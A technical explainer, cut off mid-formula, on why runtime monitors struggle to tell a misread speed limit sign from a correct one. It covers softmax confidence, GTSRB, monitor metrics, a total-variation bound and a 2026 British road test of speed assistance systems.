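# Why a runtime monitor cannot easily tell a misread road sign from a correctly read one in automated driving

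## How a car reads a road sign and what a runtime monitor does

A car's traffic sign recognition function finds a road sign in a camera image and assigns it a class, such as "speed limit 30". Carmakers were already selling it in mid-range and high-end models by 2012 (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, *Man vs. Computer*, 2012). In many cars the result only lights up a symbol on the dashboard, but in an automated car, or one whose cruise control follows the posted limit, it sets the speed. The car usually reads signs with a neural network, a program that learns from labelled example images instead of following hand-written rules. Sometimes the network misreads a sign, meaning that it assigns the wrong class, as opposed to missing the sign entirely. A runtime monitor is a component that runs beside the network while the car drives and decides whether to accept or reject the network's output.

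### From camera image to speed

*Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, divides an automated driving system into sensing, perception and control. A DNN, or deep neural network, is a neural network with many layers. Responding to a 30 sign involves all three stages. The camera captures a frame, and software may remove noise from it. A detector then draws rectangles around regions that look like signs. It often draws several around the same sign, so a further step keeps the one with the highest score and discards those that overlap it. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), describes this sequence for perception networks in general.

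Next comes classification. The classifier takes the pixels inside the rectangle and computes one raw score for each class on a fixed list. It has to pick something from that list, even for a sign that is not on it, unless the developers added a class for "none of these". A formula called softmax turns the raw scores *x* into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

confidence in class *i* = exp(*x*ᵢ) / [exp(*x*₁) + exp(*x*₂) + … + exp(*x*ₙ)]

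A simplified classifier with only three classes, 30, 50 and 80, might give an image raw scores of 2, 4 and 6. The confidence scores are then 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867, and the output is "speed limit 80, 0.867". The output is the same whether the sign was an 80 or a 30 misread as an 80. The confidence score expresses how far one raw score lies above the others, and it need not equal the chance of being right. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then presented 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of the pictures, the answer was a digit with a confidence between 0.95 and 1.

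Once the sign has been classified, the planner typically receives the class as a number, and perhaps the confidence score, but not the picture. The control part of the system plans the route and manoeuvres, calculates a trajectory and sends target values to the low-level controllers that operate the vehicle. If the car is doing 50 km/h, the new speed target makes it brake when the class is "speed limit 30" and accelerate when it is "speed limit 80".

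### What a monitor receives and what it can do

Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, restrict the term "runtime monitor" to monitors that stay outside the network and leave it unmodified. Such a monitor may receive the input image, the values the network computes in its inner layers, the final output, or some combination of these. The monitors in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) return 1 for an alert and 0 otherwise.

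The response to an alert depends on the rest of the car. Yatbaz and colleagues mention two possibilities. At Level 3 automation, where a person must be ready to take over, the system can hand control back to that person. At Level 4, where it cannot rely on a person to take over, it can start a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. Both are drastic responses to a single doubtful speed sign. A milder fallback is to discard the reading and either keep the previous limit or take one from a map. These fallbacks also carry risks. For example, if a car keeps the previous limit after leaving a 50 zone and wrongly rejecting a correct reading of 30, it will continue at 50.

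The central difficulty is that the monitor has no ground truth, meaning the actual content of the sign. Most runtime monitors can measure what they check. For example, if a controller must keep a temperature below some limit, the monitor can use a thermometer. Cheng and colleagues point out that perception offers no such measurement, so a monitor cannot detect a wrong class directly. If a second device could read signs reliably, the car could use it instead of the network. A range check only tests whether the output is a permitted value, so it would accept a 30 misread as an 80.

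The monitor has only indirect evidence, which Cheng and colleagues sort by source. Redundancy means comparing the reading with another source, such as a second sensor. Domain knowledge means checking the reading against rules, for instance that a limit of 80 is unlikely in a narrow residential street. Temporal consistency means comparing successive frames, since a sign does not change from 30 to 80 as the car approaches it. The fourth method, which applies only to neural networks, is to examine the values inside the network for patterns that did not occur in training. Each of these methods can fail. Yatbaz and colleagues observe that looking for inconsistencies works only if enough of the compared results are correct. If the network misreads a sign as 80 in every frame, comparing the frames will not reveal the error.

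A monitor also has to work quickly. Cheng and colleagues take ten frames a second as a realistic rate for a perception module. At that rate, a car going 80 km/h covers about 2.2 metres between frames, so it travels about 22 metres before a monitor that waits for ten frames raises an alert.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Safety engineers in the car industry distinguish between a part that breaks and a part that was never good enough. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers the two in separate standards. ISO 26262 mainly covers malfunctioning behaviour, where a component departs from its design. Examples include a memory error that alters one of the network's parameters, a loose camera connector, and a programming mistake that shifts the list of classes by one place. Engineers have well-established defences against such faults, such as checksums, self-tests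 and duplicate hardware.

None of these defences reacts when an intact network computes "80" from the picture of a dirty 30 sign. The camera works, the memory is sound and the program executes every instruction correctly. This is a functional insufficiency, the subject of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022). The standard covers insufficient specification, such as not defining whether the limit on an exit lane applies to through traffic, and insufficient performance, such as a classifier confusing a 3 with an 8 in low sun. Most misreadings are of the second kind. According to the standard's introduction, acceptable safety requires "the absence of unreasonable risk", whether the risk comes from failures or insufficiencies.

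Many insufficiencies show up on unusual images, such as an out-of-distribution input, which is unlike the data the network learned from, or a sign that an attacker has deliberately altered. But Schotschneider and colleagues also list generalisation errors, where the input resembles the training data and the network still gets it wrong. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) stress that networks also get many unfamiliar inputs right. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images can therefore miss some errors and flag some correct readings.

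The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), was written specifically for AI. It extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI components and ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies, and it focuses mostly on machine learning. It adds a model of how errors arise in such components, a safety life cycle, and a method for deriving safety requirements. It also treats the data set as something to specify, analyse, verify and maintain, which makes sense because the training examples largely determine what a sign reader does. Further chapters cover testing and what the manufacturer must do once the cars are on the road. The guidance applies both to AI that performs a function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it covers a monitor that is itself a neural network.

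The document's introduction does not give a permissible number of misreadings. ISO explains that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The manufacturer therefore has to build a safety argument for each project. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 may also change soon, since ISO marked the first for revision in October 2025 and the second in February 2026.

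### GTSRB, the common test set

A labelled test set does provide ground truth, and a widely used one for road signs is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp and colleagues made it from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs, dropped the rarest classes and the signs with fewer than 30 images, and kept 30 images of each remaining sign. That left 51,840 images in 43 classes, of which 12,630 form the test set. All images of one physical sign are in the same part of the data, so a classifier cannot score by recognising a sign it was trained on.

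Accuracy on this set was high from the start. In the 2011 competition, a committee of neural networks classified 99.46% of the test images correctly and got about 68 wrong. The best human participant scored 99.22%, the human average was 98.84%, and a simpler statistical method reached 95.68%. When most of the methods, or the human participants, misclassified a speed limit sign, they usually mistook it for another speed limit sign. They got the round shape and red border right but the number wrong. Such errors are awkward for a car because every sign in this group gives a valid target speed.

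These figures are weak evidence of how well a car reads signs on a public road. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik, the Bochum institute behind the benchmark, each GTSRB image is cropped to one sign with a margin of about 10%. Because the sign has already been located, the set cannot test whether a system misses signs or reads one that applies to another lane. The institute's companion set, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, uses full camera images but has only 900 of them. Both sets come from Germany, and an American speed limit sign, a white rectangle with words on it, looks very different from a German one. GTSRB also has no images of night driving.

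The test set also has limits for evaluating monitors. Its 12,630 images show only about 421 physical signs, with 30 images of each, and errors cluster on particular signs. A single overexposed right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the committee's errors. The committee misread about half of the images of that sign, so comparing frames would probably have exposed the problem. But the test set can't be used to test a monitor that compares frames, because the organisers shuffled the images and removed the information about their order.

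### Measuring a monitor

A reading is either right or wrong, and the monitor either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 readings, of which 100 are wrong, and a monitor that rejects 80% of the wrong readings and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading is wrong** | Caught misreading (true positive, TP): 80 | Missed misreading (false negative, FN): 20 |
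| **Reading is correct** | False alarm (false positive, FP): 495 | Normal operation (true negative, TN): 9,405 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts, with *n* for the total number of readings.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 13.9% |
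| Safety gain | TP / *n* | 0.0080 |
| Residual hazard | FN / *n* | 0.0020 |
| Availability cost | FP / *n* | 0.0495 |

Precision, the share of alarms that are justified, is low here even though the monitor catches four out of five misreadings. Correct readings outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a small false alarm rate produces many false alarms. A more accurate network would lower precision further, to about 7% if only 50 of the 10,000 readings were wrong and the monitor's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same.

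Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost come from Guerin and colleagues, who defined them more generally. They assign two scores to whatever happens after a prediction: *S* for how safe it is and *M* for how well the vehicle gets on with its journey. Averaged over all situations,

safety gain = *S*(with monitor) − *S*(without monitor)

residual hazard = *S*(perfect perception) − *S*(with monitor)

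availability cost = *M*(without monitor) − *M*(with monitor)

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the network alone. Dario and colleagues use the counting formulas in the table, which follow if *S* is 0 for an accepted wrong reading and 1 otherwise, and *M* is 0 for a rejected correct reading and 1 otherwise. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to a monitor for automated driving.

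Dario and colleagues measured all three on a network that finds runways in images of landing approaches. The network made an error on 20.2% of the test images. A monitor that examined its internal values achieved a safety gain of 0.040 at an availability cost of 0.066, meaning that it caught about 20% of the errors and rejected about 8% of the images the network had handled correctly. Adding two more monitors in series raised the safety gain to 0.097, so that nearly half of the errors were caught. It also raised the availability cost to 0.311, with about 39% of the correctly handled images rejected. Any road sign monitor involves the same trade-off between catching errors and rejecting correct results.

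Counting misreadings gives them all equal weight, although some are more serious than others. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that reads a 30 sign as a 20, which is far less serious than reading a stop sign as a 30. Their general definitions allow for this, since the safety score can depend on both the true class and the predicted one. False alarms can also reduce safety, although counting treats them as only an inconvenience. In Guerin and colleagues' test of a drone that must find an emergency landing spot, the monitor sometimes rejected a good spot when no other was available. A false alarm is also unsafe when it makes a car discard a correct reading of 30 and keep the old limit of 50.

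In a driving simulation by Guerin and colleagues, a monitor scored well frame by frame but much worse when judged by what happened to the car. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and an alert from the monitor triggered emergency braking. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with various disturbances in the camera image. The frame-by-frame scores were a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. Yet the monitor prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%, partly because one emergency stop ended the run. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of the field, favours comparing what happens to the car with and without the monitor, because this counts both the accidents it avoids and its unnecessary interventions.

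## A 30 sign read as 80: why checks on the output pass

In scene A, a car is driving through a town at 30 km/h, under a limit of 30, and passes another 30 sign. The network finds the sign but reads it as 80. In scene B, the same car, at the same speed and under the same limit, reaches the edge of the town and passes an 80 sign, which the network reads correctly.

| | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
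| Sign at the roadside | 30 | 80 |
| Reading | 80 | 80 |
| Previous limit | 30 | 30 |
| Speed when passing the sign | 30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| New target speed | 80 km/h | 80 km/h |

The 30 sign read as 80 is a made-up example, but errors of this size do occur. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) report that one of the frequent confusions in their experiments was a 20 sign read as 70.

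A short formula describes what the planner does with the reading:

action = *f*(reading, vehicle state)

The vehicle state includes the car's own speed, acceleration and steering angle. A function returns the same result for the same inputs. Both scenes supply a reading of 80 and a speed of 30 km/h, so both produce the same command to accelerate to 80 km/h. At a gentle 1.5 m/s², this takes about nine seconds and 140 metres. The accelerator position and motor torque depend on the command, so they are also the same in both scenes. A real planner has further inputs, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, but a slow vehicle ahead would hold the car back equally in A and B.

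Misreading a 30 sign as 80 produces the same output as correctly reading an 80 sign, and only the danger differs. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 58 metres from 80 km/h. A country road usually has 58 metres of clear distance ahead, but a street with parked cars and children often doesn't.

*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception components, defines a misperception as a pair (*x*, *y*) in which *y* ≠ *T*(*x*), where *x* is the image, *y* is the component's output and *T*(*x*) is the correct output for that image. An output of 80 is therefore wrong if the image shows a 30 sign and correct if it shows an 80 sign. A check that receives only *y* cannot distinguish these two cases.

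### Four checks on the output

Traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions and often take the output of its perception component for granted, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. Engineers can apply such checks to a speed limit and the car's response to it.

The simplest check is a range check, which tests whether the output is a permitted speed limit. Since 80 is permitted, a 30 sign misread as 80 and an 80 sign read correctly both pass. The check rarely catches a misread sign because the speed limits on the classifier's fixed list are normally real ones. It is more useful against mistakes elsewhere in the software, and some production cars have displayed limits that do not exist in law.

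A monitor could also compare the new limit with the last one and reject any increase of more than 40 km/h, such as a jump from 30 to 80. This rule would prevent the acceleration in scene A. But it would reject the correct reading in scene B, and at every similar town exit, leaving the car doing 30 on a road where everyone else is doing 80. It would still accept a 30 misread as 50, 60 or 70.

A limit on acceleration applies to the planner's command, not the sign reading. If the limit is 3 m/s², the command of 1.5 m/s² passes in both scenes. With a tighter limit of 0.5 m/s², the car in scene A would still reach 80 km/h, but after 28 seconds instead of nine.

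Finally, a monitor can compare the target speed with the actual speed. The difference is 50 km/h when the car passes the sign, and it shrinks to zero over the next nine seconds. If the throttle were stuck, the difference would not shrink. In scene A the throttle works, so the car reaches the wrong target speed and the check passes.

All four checks are worth having because they catch the malfunctions that ISO 26262 mainly covers. Checks of this kind can also catch some perception errors if the output describes something physical. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a simplified monitor for critical errors in position and speed, such as a position that is off by half a lane, about one metre. A monitor can catch such errors because a lorry cannot jump sideways between two camera frames and a second sensor can measure where it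 is, but the laws of motion do not restrict the number on a sign.

### An upper limit for any monitor

More elaborate rules would not help as long as they worked with the same information. A short result from statistics makes this exact. Let *z* stand for whatever the monitor receives, which could be the reading alone, the reading with a confidence score, or the whole image. Let *P*₁ be the distribution of *z* when the reading is wrong and *P*₀ its distribution when the reading is correct. Then, for any monitor,

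detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV(*P*₁, *P*₀)

TV is the total variation distance, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much two distributions differ. To calculate it, take the difference in probability for every possible *z*, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the result:

TV(*P*₁, *P*₀) = ½ Σ |*P*₁(*z*) − *P*₀(*z*)|

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no value of *z* in common. A monitor can reject wrong readings more often than correct ones only to the extent that its observations differ between the two.

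This bound is general rather than specific to road signs. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) state it in *Blind to What They Can Fix* for runtime checks on software written by AI agents. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies the same inequality to how well a program can distinguish AI-written text from human writing.

The proof is brief. Let *r*(*z*) be the probability that the monitor rejects when it receives *z*. For most monitors this is always 0 or 1, but the proof also covers a monitor that makes random choices. The detection rate is Σ *r*(*z*)*P*₁(*z*) and the false alarm rate is Σ *r*(*z*)*P*₀(*z*), so the difference between them is

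Σ *r*(*z*) [*P*₁(*z*) − *P*₀(*z*)]

Terms for values of *z* that are more common among correct readings are negative or zero. Dropping them and setting *r*(*z*) to 1 in the others cannot make the sum smaller. The new sum is the total amount by which *P*₁ exceeds *P*₀. Both distributions add up to 1, so *P*₀ exceeds *P*₁ by the same total amount elsewhere. Each amount is therefore the total variation distance, ½ Σ |*P*₁(*z*) − *P*₀(*z*)|.

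The proof also shows that a monitor reaches the limit if it rejects exactly those values of *z* that are more common among wrong readings than among correct ones. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) present this as a form of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. In their version, the false alarm rate and the share of missed errors add up to at least 1 − TV.

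For scenes A and B, a monitor that receives only the reading gets *z* = "80" both times. Among readings of 80, *P*₁ and *P*₀ both give this value a probability of 1, so the distance between them is zero. Whether the monitor rejects all such readings, accepts them all or decides at random, its detection rate will equal its false alarm rate. Adding the planner's command to *z* doesn't help, because the command depends only on the reading and the vehicle state, which are the same in both scenes. More computing power doesn't help either, because even a large neural network would receive the same input in both scenes.

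The bound is an upper limit, and a badly designed monitor may perform far below it. Developers need labelled examples of wrong readings to estimate the distance, and an estimate from daytime images may not hold at night. Cao and colleagues add that the bound covers everything supplied to the monitor, including stored records of normal operation, but does not show which useful observations a designer has left out.

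Their experiments, on software rather than cars, show how much those observations can matter. AI agents wrote programs for tasks such as playing the submarine game Seaquest, along with checks to detect failures. The researchers then altered the game, for example by swapping the up and down controls, so that many programs failed even though all their actions remained valid. The checks missed 52% of the failures in Seaquest. When the researchers kept the programs unchanged but extended the checks to related statistics in the execution records, the share of missed failures fell to about 4%. With unrelated statistics instead, it was 50%. A general monitor that reacted to any unusual statistic missed only 5% of the failures, but it also raised an alarm in 69% of the cases where a program could still handle the altered game.

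### An example with 10,000 signs

The numbers in this example are invented. A car passes 10,000 speed limit signs: 6,000 are 30 signs and 4,000 are 80 signs. The network reads 1% of the 30 signs as 80, and it reads 99% of the 80 signs correctly. It therefore outputs "80" 4,020 times. Of these readings, 3,960 are correct and 60 (about 1.5%) are wrong.

A monitor that receives only the output has to treat all 4,020 readings alike. Accepting them lets all 60 misreadings through, while rejecting them catches all 60 but also raises 3,960 false alarms and means the car can never act on an 80 sign. Rejecting one reading in ten at random would catch about six misreadings and raise about 396 false alarms. The precision would be 1.5%, the same as the share of misreadings among all 4,020 readings.

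The distance is zero only among readings of the same value. The network also misreads 40 of the signs that show 80. If it reads them all as 30, then 60% of wrong readings are "80", compared with 40% of correct readings, and the distance between the two distributions is 0.2. But to use that difference, the monitor would have to reject every reading of 80.

Now suppose the monitor also receives a score that lets it catch 40 of the 60 misreadings while rejecting 5% of the 3,960 correct readings of 80. It then raises 238 alarms, of which 198 are false, so its precision is about 17%. The detection rate is 67% and the false alarm rate 5%, so by the bound, the distributions of the score for wrong and correct readings must be at least 0.62 apart. The score is therefore informative, but most alarms are still false and 20 misreadings still pass. Among the readings that the monitor accepts, the share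 of errors falls from 1.5% to 0.5%.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what each alarm triggers. Frequent false alarms can make the car repeatedly switch off the function and hand control back to the driver, a problem that *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* raises in its comparison of monitors. The paper therefore tests both whether a monitor stops the hazardous errors and whether it ignores the harmless ones.

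Precision also depends on where the car is driving. Suppose the same car stays in town, where 9,900 of its 10,000 signs are 30 signs and only 100 are 80 signs. The network, with unchanged error rates, now outputs "80" just 198 times, and 99 of those readings are wrong. The same monitor would catch 66 of them and raise about five false alarms, for a precision of around 93%. Precision is higher only because a reading of 80 is much less likely to be correct in town, and a monitor can use this fact only if it receives some information about the surroundings.

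### Why the confidence score helps only partly

The network's own confidence score is the obvious candidate for the extra score, since the classifier already computes it, and it does help identify errors. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), an early study that used GTSRB, rejected the 1% of images with a confidence below 0.51, which left an error rate of 0.24%. Getting down to a single error required rejecting every image with a confidence below 0.94, or 6.67% of the 12,569 test images (about 840). If the system made about as many errors as the best one in the 2011 competition, which got 68 images wrong, more than nine in ten of those rejections were false alarms.

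This is still a respectable result for cropped daytime images similar to the training data. It also depends on choosing the right threshold, and the researchers could check the effect of each threshold against the correct labels. A developer has to fix the threshold before the car is on the road, where the images may be quite different.

Developers often try to make confidence scores match how often the network is right. If the scores are calibrated, 90% of the readings with a score of 0.9 are correct. Calibration is useful for estimating risk, but it does not necessarily help to find the errors. In the example with 10,000 signs, the network could give each of its 4,020 readings of 80 a score of 0.985. These scores would be calibrated, because 98.5% of the readings are correct, but a monitor could not use them to find the 60 wrong readings, which would have the same score as the rest.

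*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* warns that in practice the scores often overstate how reliable a prediction is. The digit classifier that was almost certain about pictures of clothing is an extreme case. Gao and colleagues likewise note that a high probability does not always mean a road sign was read correctly. If the network in scene A gives the misread sign a score of 0.97, and correctly read 80 signs often get the same score, a threshold cannot separate them. An attacker who alters a sign may aim for this result.

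The survey also reports that confidence-based methods have shown promise in detecting unfamiliar objects, changed image conditions and deliberate attacks, but appear to do worse at detecting the network's actual errors. This is a serious weakness for road signs, because the network can misread a sign in an image that looks ordinary.

Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all raw scores by a constant before applying softmax. In the earlier three-class example, with raw scores of 2, 4 and 6, dividing by 3 lowers the confidence in "80" from 0.867 to 0.563. In their experiment with digits and clothing, Cheng and colleagues used the same constant and rejected every image with a confidence below 0.6. This removed a large part of the clothing images, while performance on digits held up.

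Temperature scaling adds no information about the sign, though. With two classes, it leaves the order of the readings unchanged, so a monitor could make the same decisions from the original scores with a different threshold. With more classes, the order can change, which may make the scores easier to use, but the monitor is still limited by the information in the raw scores.

### When the car reads an 80 sign as 30

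Reading an 80 sign as 30 is dangerous too, so a designer cannot avoid the problem by choosing the lower limit whenever there is doubt. Suppose a car on an 80 road brakes to 30 km/h for no visible reason, and the driver behind brakes just as hard but 1.5 seconds later. The gap between the cars shrinks by the drop in speed, 50 km/h, times the delay. That is about 21 metres, so a following distance of 20 metres would not be enough.

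The output checks also miss a sign misread as 30. Thirty is a permitted value, and a drop from 80 to 30 is normal at the entrance to some towns. The braking can stay within its limits, and the car reaches its target speed. A monitor that examines only increases would miss this error too.

How dangerous the error is depends on the situation. On an empty road, an unnecessary slowdown only delays the trip. Similarly, *The missing link* notes that overlooking a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while overlooking a distant one may be harmless. The fallback also has risks. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* points out that handing control to a human can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

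Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to identify possible failures in advance and rank them by how probable they are, how severe their effects are and how likely someone is to detect them before they do harm. Gao and colleagues apply the method to road signs and assign a severity level to each confusion, but they leave out the detection factor because the system works in real time. Their risk score is therefore probability times severity. In effect, this treats every misreading as undetected, which is a reasonable assumption for a car that checks only its outputs.

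### What else a monitor can receive

The bound rules out detection only when the monitor's observations are the same in both scenes. Scenes A and B differ in many ways that the output does not reflect, and a monitor can receive some of that information. It is therefore hard, but not always impossible, for a monitor to tell a misreading from a correct reading.

| Source of information | How scene A might differ from scene B | When the difference disappears |
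|---|---|---|
| The scene | Houses and parked cars line the street, or the sign is dirty | A clean, well-lit 30 sign stands on an open road |
| The network's inner state | The inner layers contain unusual values | The misread sign produces values typical of an 80 sign |
| Time | The reading switches between 30 and 80 as the car approaches | The network makes the same error in every frame |
| The map | The map gives a limit of 30 | The map is out of date, or the car is matched to the wrong road |
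| Other networks | A second network reads 30 | Both networks share the same weakness |
| Other sensors | A second camera has a clearer view | The same dirt or damage spoils both views |

The camera image contains most of the missing information. People read about 99% of the GTSRB test images correctly, so images of 30 signs and 80 signs are usually easy to distinguish, although the ones that a network misreads may be harder than average. The total variation distance could therefore be large for a monitor that receives the image. However, to make full use of the image, the monitor would have to recognise the number on the sign, which is the task the network has just failed. A simpler monitor can instead look for indications of possible error, such as blur or glare. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* states that a monitor less complex than the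 component it checks can detect only some of that component's errors.

Other types of sensor offer only limited help in catching a misread sign. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can confirm that a flat round object stands at the roadside, which helps in finding signs or measuring their position. But *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* concludes that simple sensor signals cannot adequately monitor a purely semantic task such as classification, which determines what an object means.

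Time is the easiest source to use, because the camera supplies new frames anyway. The benefit of comparing them depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose a network has a 1% chance of misreading a 30 sign as 80 in any one frame, and the car takes a majority vote over ten frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of six or more wrong readings is about two in ten billion. But the 1% could also arise because one sign in a hundred has a mark that makes the network read the 3 as an 8 every time. Then the vote is still wrong for 1% of the signs. For those signs the monitor receives "80" ten times in a row, just as it would for a real 80 sign, so the distance is zero again. Real errors often fall between these two extremes, as with the overexposed sign in GTSRB that the winning committee misread in about half of its images.

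## Wrong speed limits in three production cars on British roads

Cars already on sale sometimes display the wrong speed limit. In June 2026, the British vehicle testing organisation Thatcham Research published a road test of intelligent speed assistance. This system determines and displays the current limit, and either warns a driver who exceeds it or holds the car back. The testers drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 for more than three weeks, covering just over 4,500 miles, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

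The EU has required the system in every new car since July 2024. Jervis points out in *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars* that Great Britain has no such law, though Northern Ireland does, and that most new cars sold in Britain have the system anyway.

### Correct distance and correct changes

Thatcham scored each car in two ways. The distance-based measure, which the EU uses for approval, is the share of the distance for which the car displayed the right limit. The event-based measure is the share of limit changes that the car displayed correctly. Thatcham disregarded response times of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

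| Car | Distance with the right limit | Limit changes shown correctly |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The MG got about one change in four wrong, although its distance score was above 90%. The Tesla and the BMW have almost equal distance scores, but the Tesla got 17.4% of the changes wrong and the BMW 9.7%.

An invented 40-mile drive shows how the two scores can differ so much.

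| Stretch | Length | Real limit (mph) | Displayed limit (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 miles | 70 | 70 |
| Country road | 6 miles | 60 | 60 |
| Village | 1 mile | 30 | 50 |
| Country road | 2 miles | 60 | 60 |
| Town | 1 mile | 30 | 30 |

The display is right for 39 of the 40 miles, or 97.5%. The car gets three of the four limit changes right, or 75%. The long motorway stretch accounts for most of the distance score, although the car had to determine only one limit there. The error is in the village, where people are more likely to be crossing the road.

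Thatcham's results suggest a similar pattern. The MG displayed a wrong limit for 8.7% of the distance and got 25.7% of the changes wrong. If every error began at a change of limit, the MG's average error lasted for about a third of the average distance between changes, and the BMW's for about a sixth. Either the errors fell mostly on short stretches or the cars soon corrected them.

The event-based measure is more useful for judging a runtime monitor, because the monitor has to accept or reject each new limit when it arrives. By then, a car with cruise control may already be changing speed.

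### What a list of permitted limits would catch

All three cars displayed speed limits that Thatcham says are not legal in the UK. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports multiple instances of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. The usual limits on British public roads are 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 mph, so a check that accepts only these six values would reject all four. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's principal engineer for driver assistance, recommends such a filter, with permitted limits set for each market.

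The filter has to vary by country because 100 is an ordinary limit in countries that use km/h. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which contains the EU's approval rules for speed assistance, allows the car to detect the country or the driver to select it. If the driver forgets to change the setting after crossing a border, the filter will use the wrong list of limits.

With the right list, this range check would cause almost no false alarms on public roads. British car parks and private estates have 5 or 10 mph signs. A few of the strange displays may therefore have been accurate readings of signs that did not apply to the road, and rejecting them would also be correct.

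However, rejecting "100" does not establish the actual limit, and the previous limit may no longer apply. The filter is mainly useful for preventing the most extreme responses, such as braking towards 5 mph on a motorway.

The range check accepts a wrong limit if it is legal elsewhere on British roads. Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla's wrong limits were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's were much further out. The six usual limits allow twelve possible errors of 10 mph, and only two of them, 20 shown as 10 and 70 shown as 80, produce a value outside the list. A range check would therefore probably miss most of the Tesla's errors. Larger errors fall outside the list more often, but a 30 limit shown as 60 or 70 would still pass.

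Even an error of 10 mph can matter. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 26 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 41 metres from 40 mph. The event-based score weights a 10 mph error the same as a 30 mph limit shown as 70. The BMW's errors were rarer but larger than the Tesla's, so its higher score does not prove that its errors were less dangerous overall.

The published results of Thatcham's test do not divide the errors into illegal and legal values, so it is unknown how much the filter would have helped. Awan reports "multiple instances" of the illegal limits without a count, and FleetPoint's *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* gives only examples. If, for illustration, a tenth of the MG's errors had been illegal values, the filter would have flagged about 2.6 wrong limits per 100 changes and let the other 23 through.

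### Misreadings, missed signs and map errors

The event-based scores cover more than misread signs, so they are not error rates for sign-reading networks. Autocar says the BMW's errors include changes the system did not show as well as those it identified incorrectly. A limit that appeared three seconds late presumably also counted as an error. In the invented drive, the car would get the same two scores if it missed the village sign and continued to display 60, but a monitor that checks readings would then have nothing to check.

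The displayed limit may not come from the camera. Speed assistance can use a camera, satellite navigation, an electronic map or a combination, and Thatcham tested the limit shown to the driver. Al-Ani attributes some of the Tesla's errors to poorer map data in the countryside, which is a different fault from misreading a sign. The Tesla also had trouble with LED speed limit signs. These are harder for cameras to read because LEDs can flicker too fast for the eye to see, and a short exposure may catch part of the number unlit.

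The British national speed limit sign is a white disc with a black diagonal stripe and no number. For a car, it normally means 60 mph on a single carriageway and 70 mph on a dual carriageway. A network can classify this sign correctly and the car can still display the wrong limit because it has misidentified the type of road.

For these reasons, the MG's 74.3% in Thatcham's test of the whole chain from the road to the dashboard is not comparable with the 99% accuracy that networks reach on GTSRB's cropped images.

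The sample is also small. Thatcham told Autocar that the three systems are representative of 10% of those in new cars, so most of the market is untested. None of the reports gives the number of limit changes behind the percentages, so a reader cannot calculate their margin of error. The test is good evidence that approved cars often display wrong limits, but weaker evidence of how often a camera misreads a sign.

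### What the EU requires for approval

The MG's distance score in Britain was just above the EU's threshold of 90%. To test a system for approval, the European Commission requires a drive of 400 km on public roads. At least a quarter of the distance must be on urban roads, a quarter on non-urban roads and a quarter on motorways or similar roads, and at least 15% must be in darkness. The score is

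TP_D = (*d*_correct / *d*_total) × 100%

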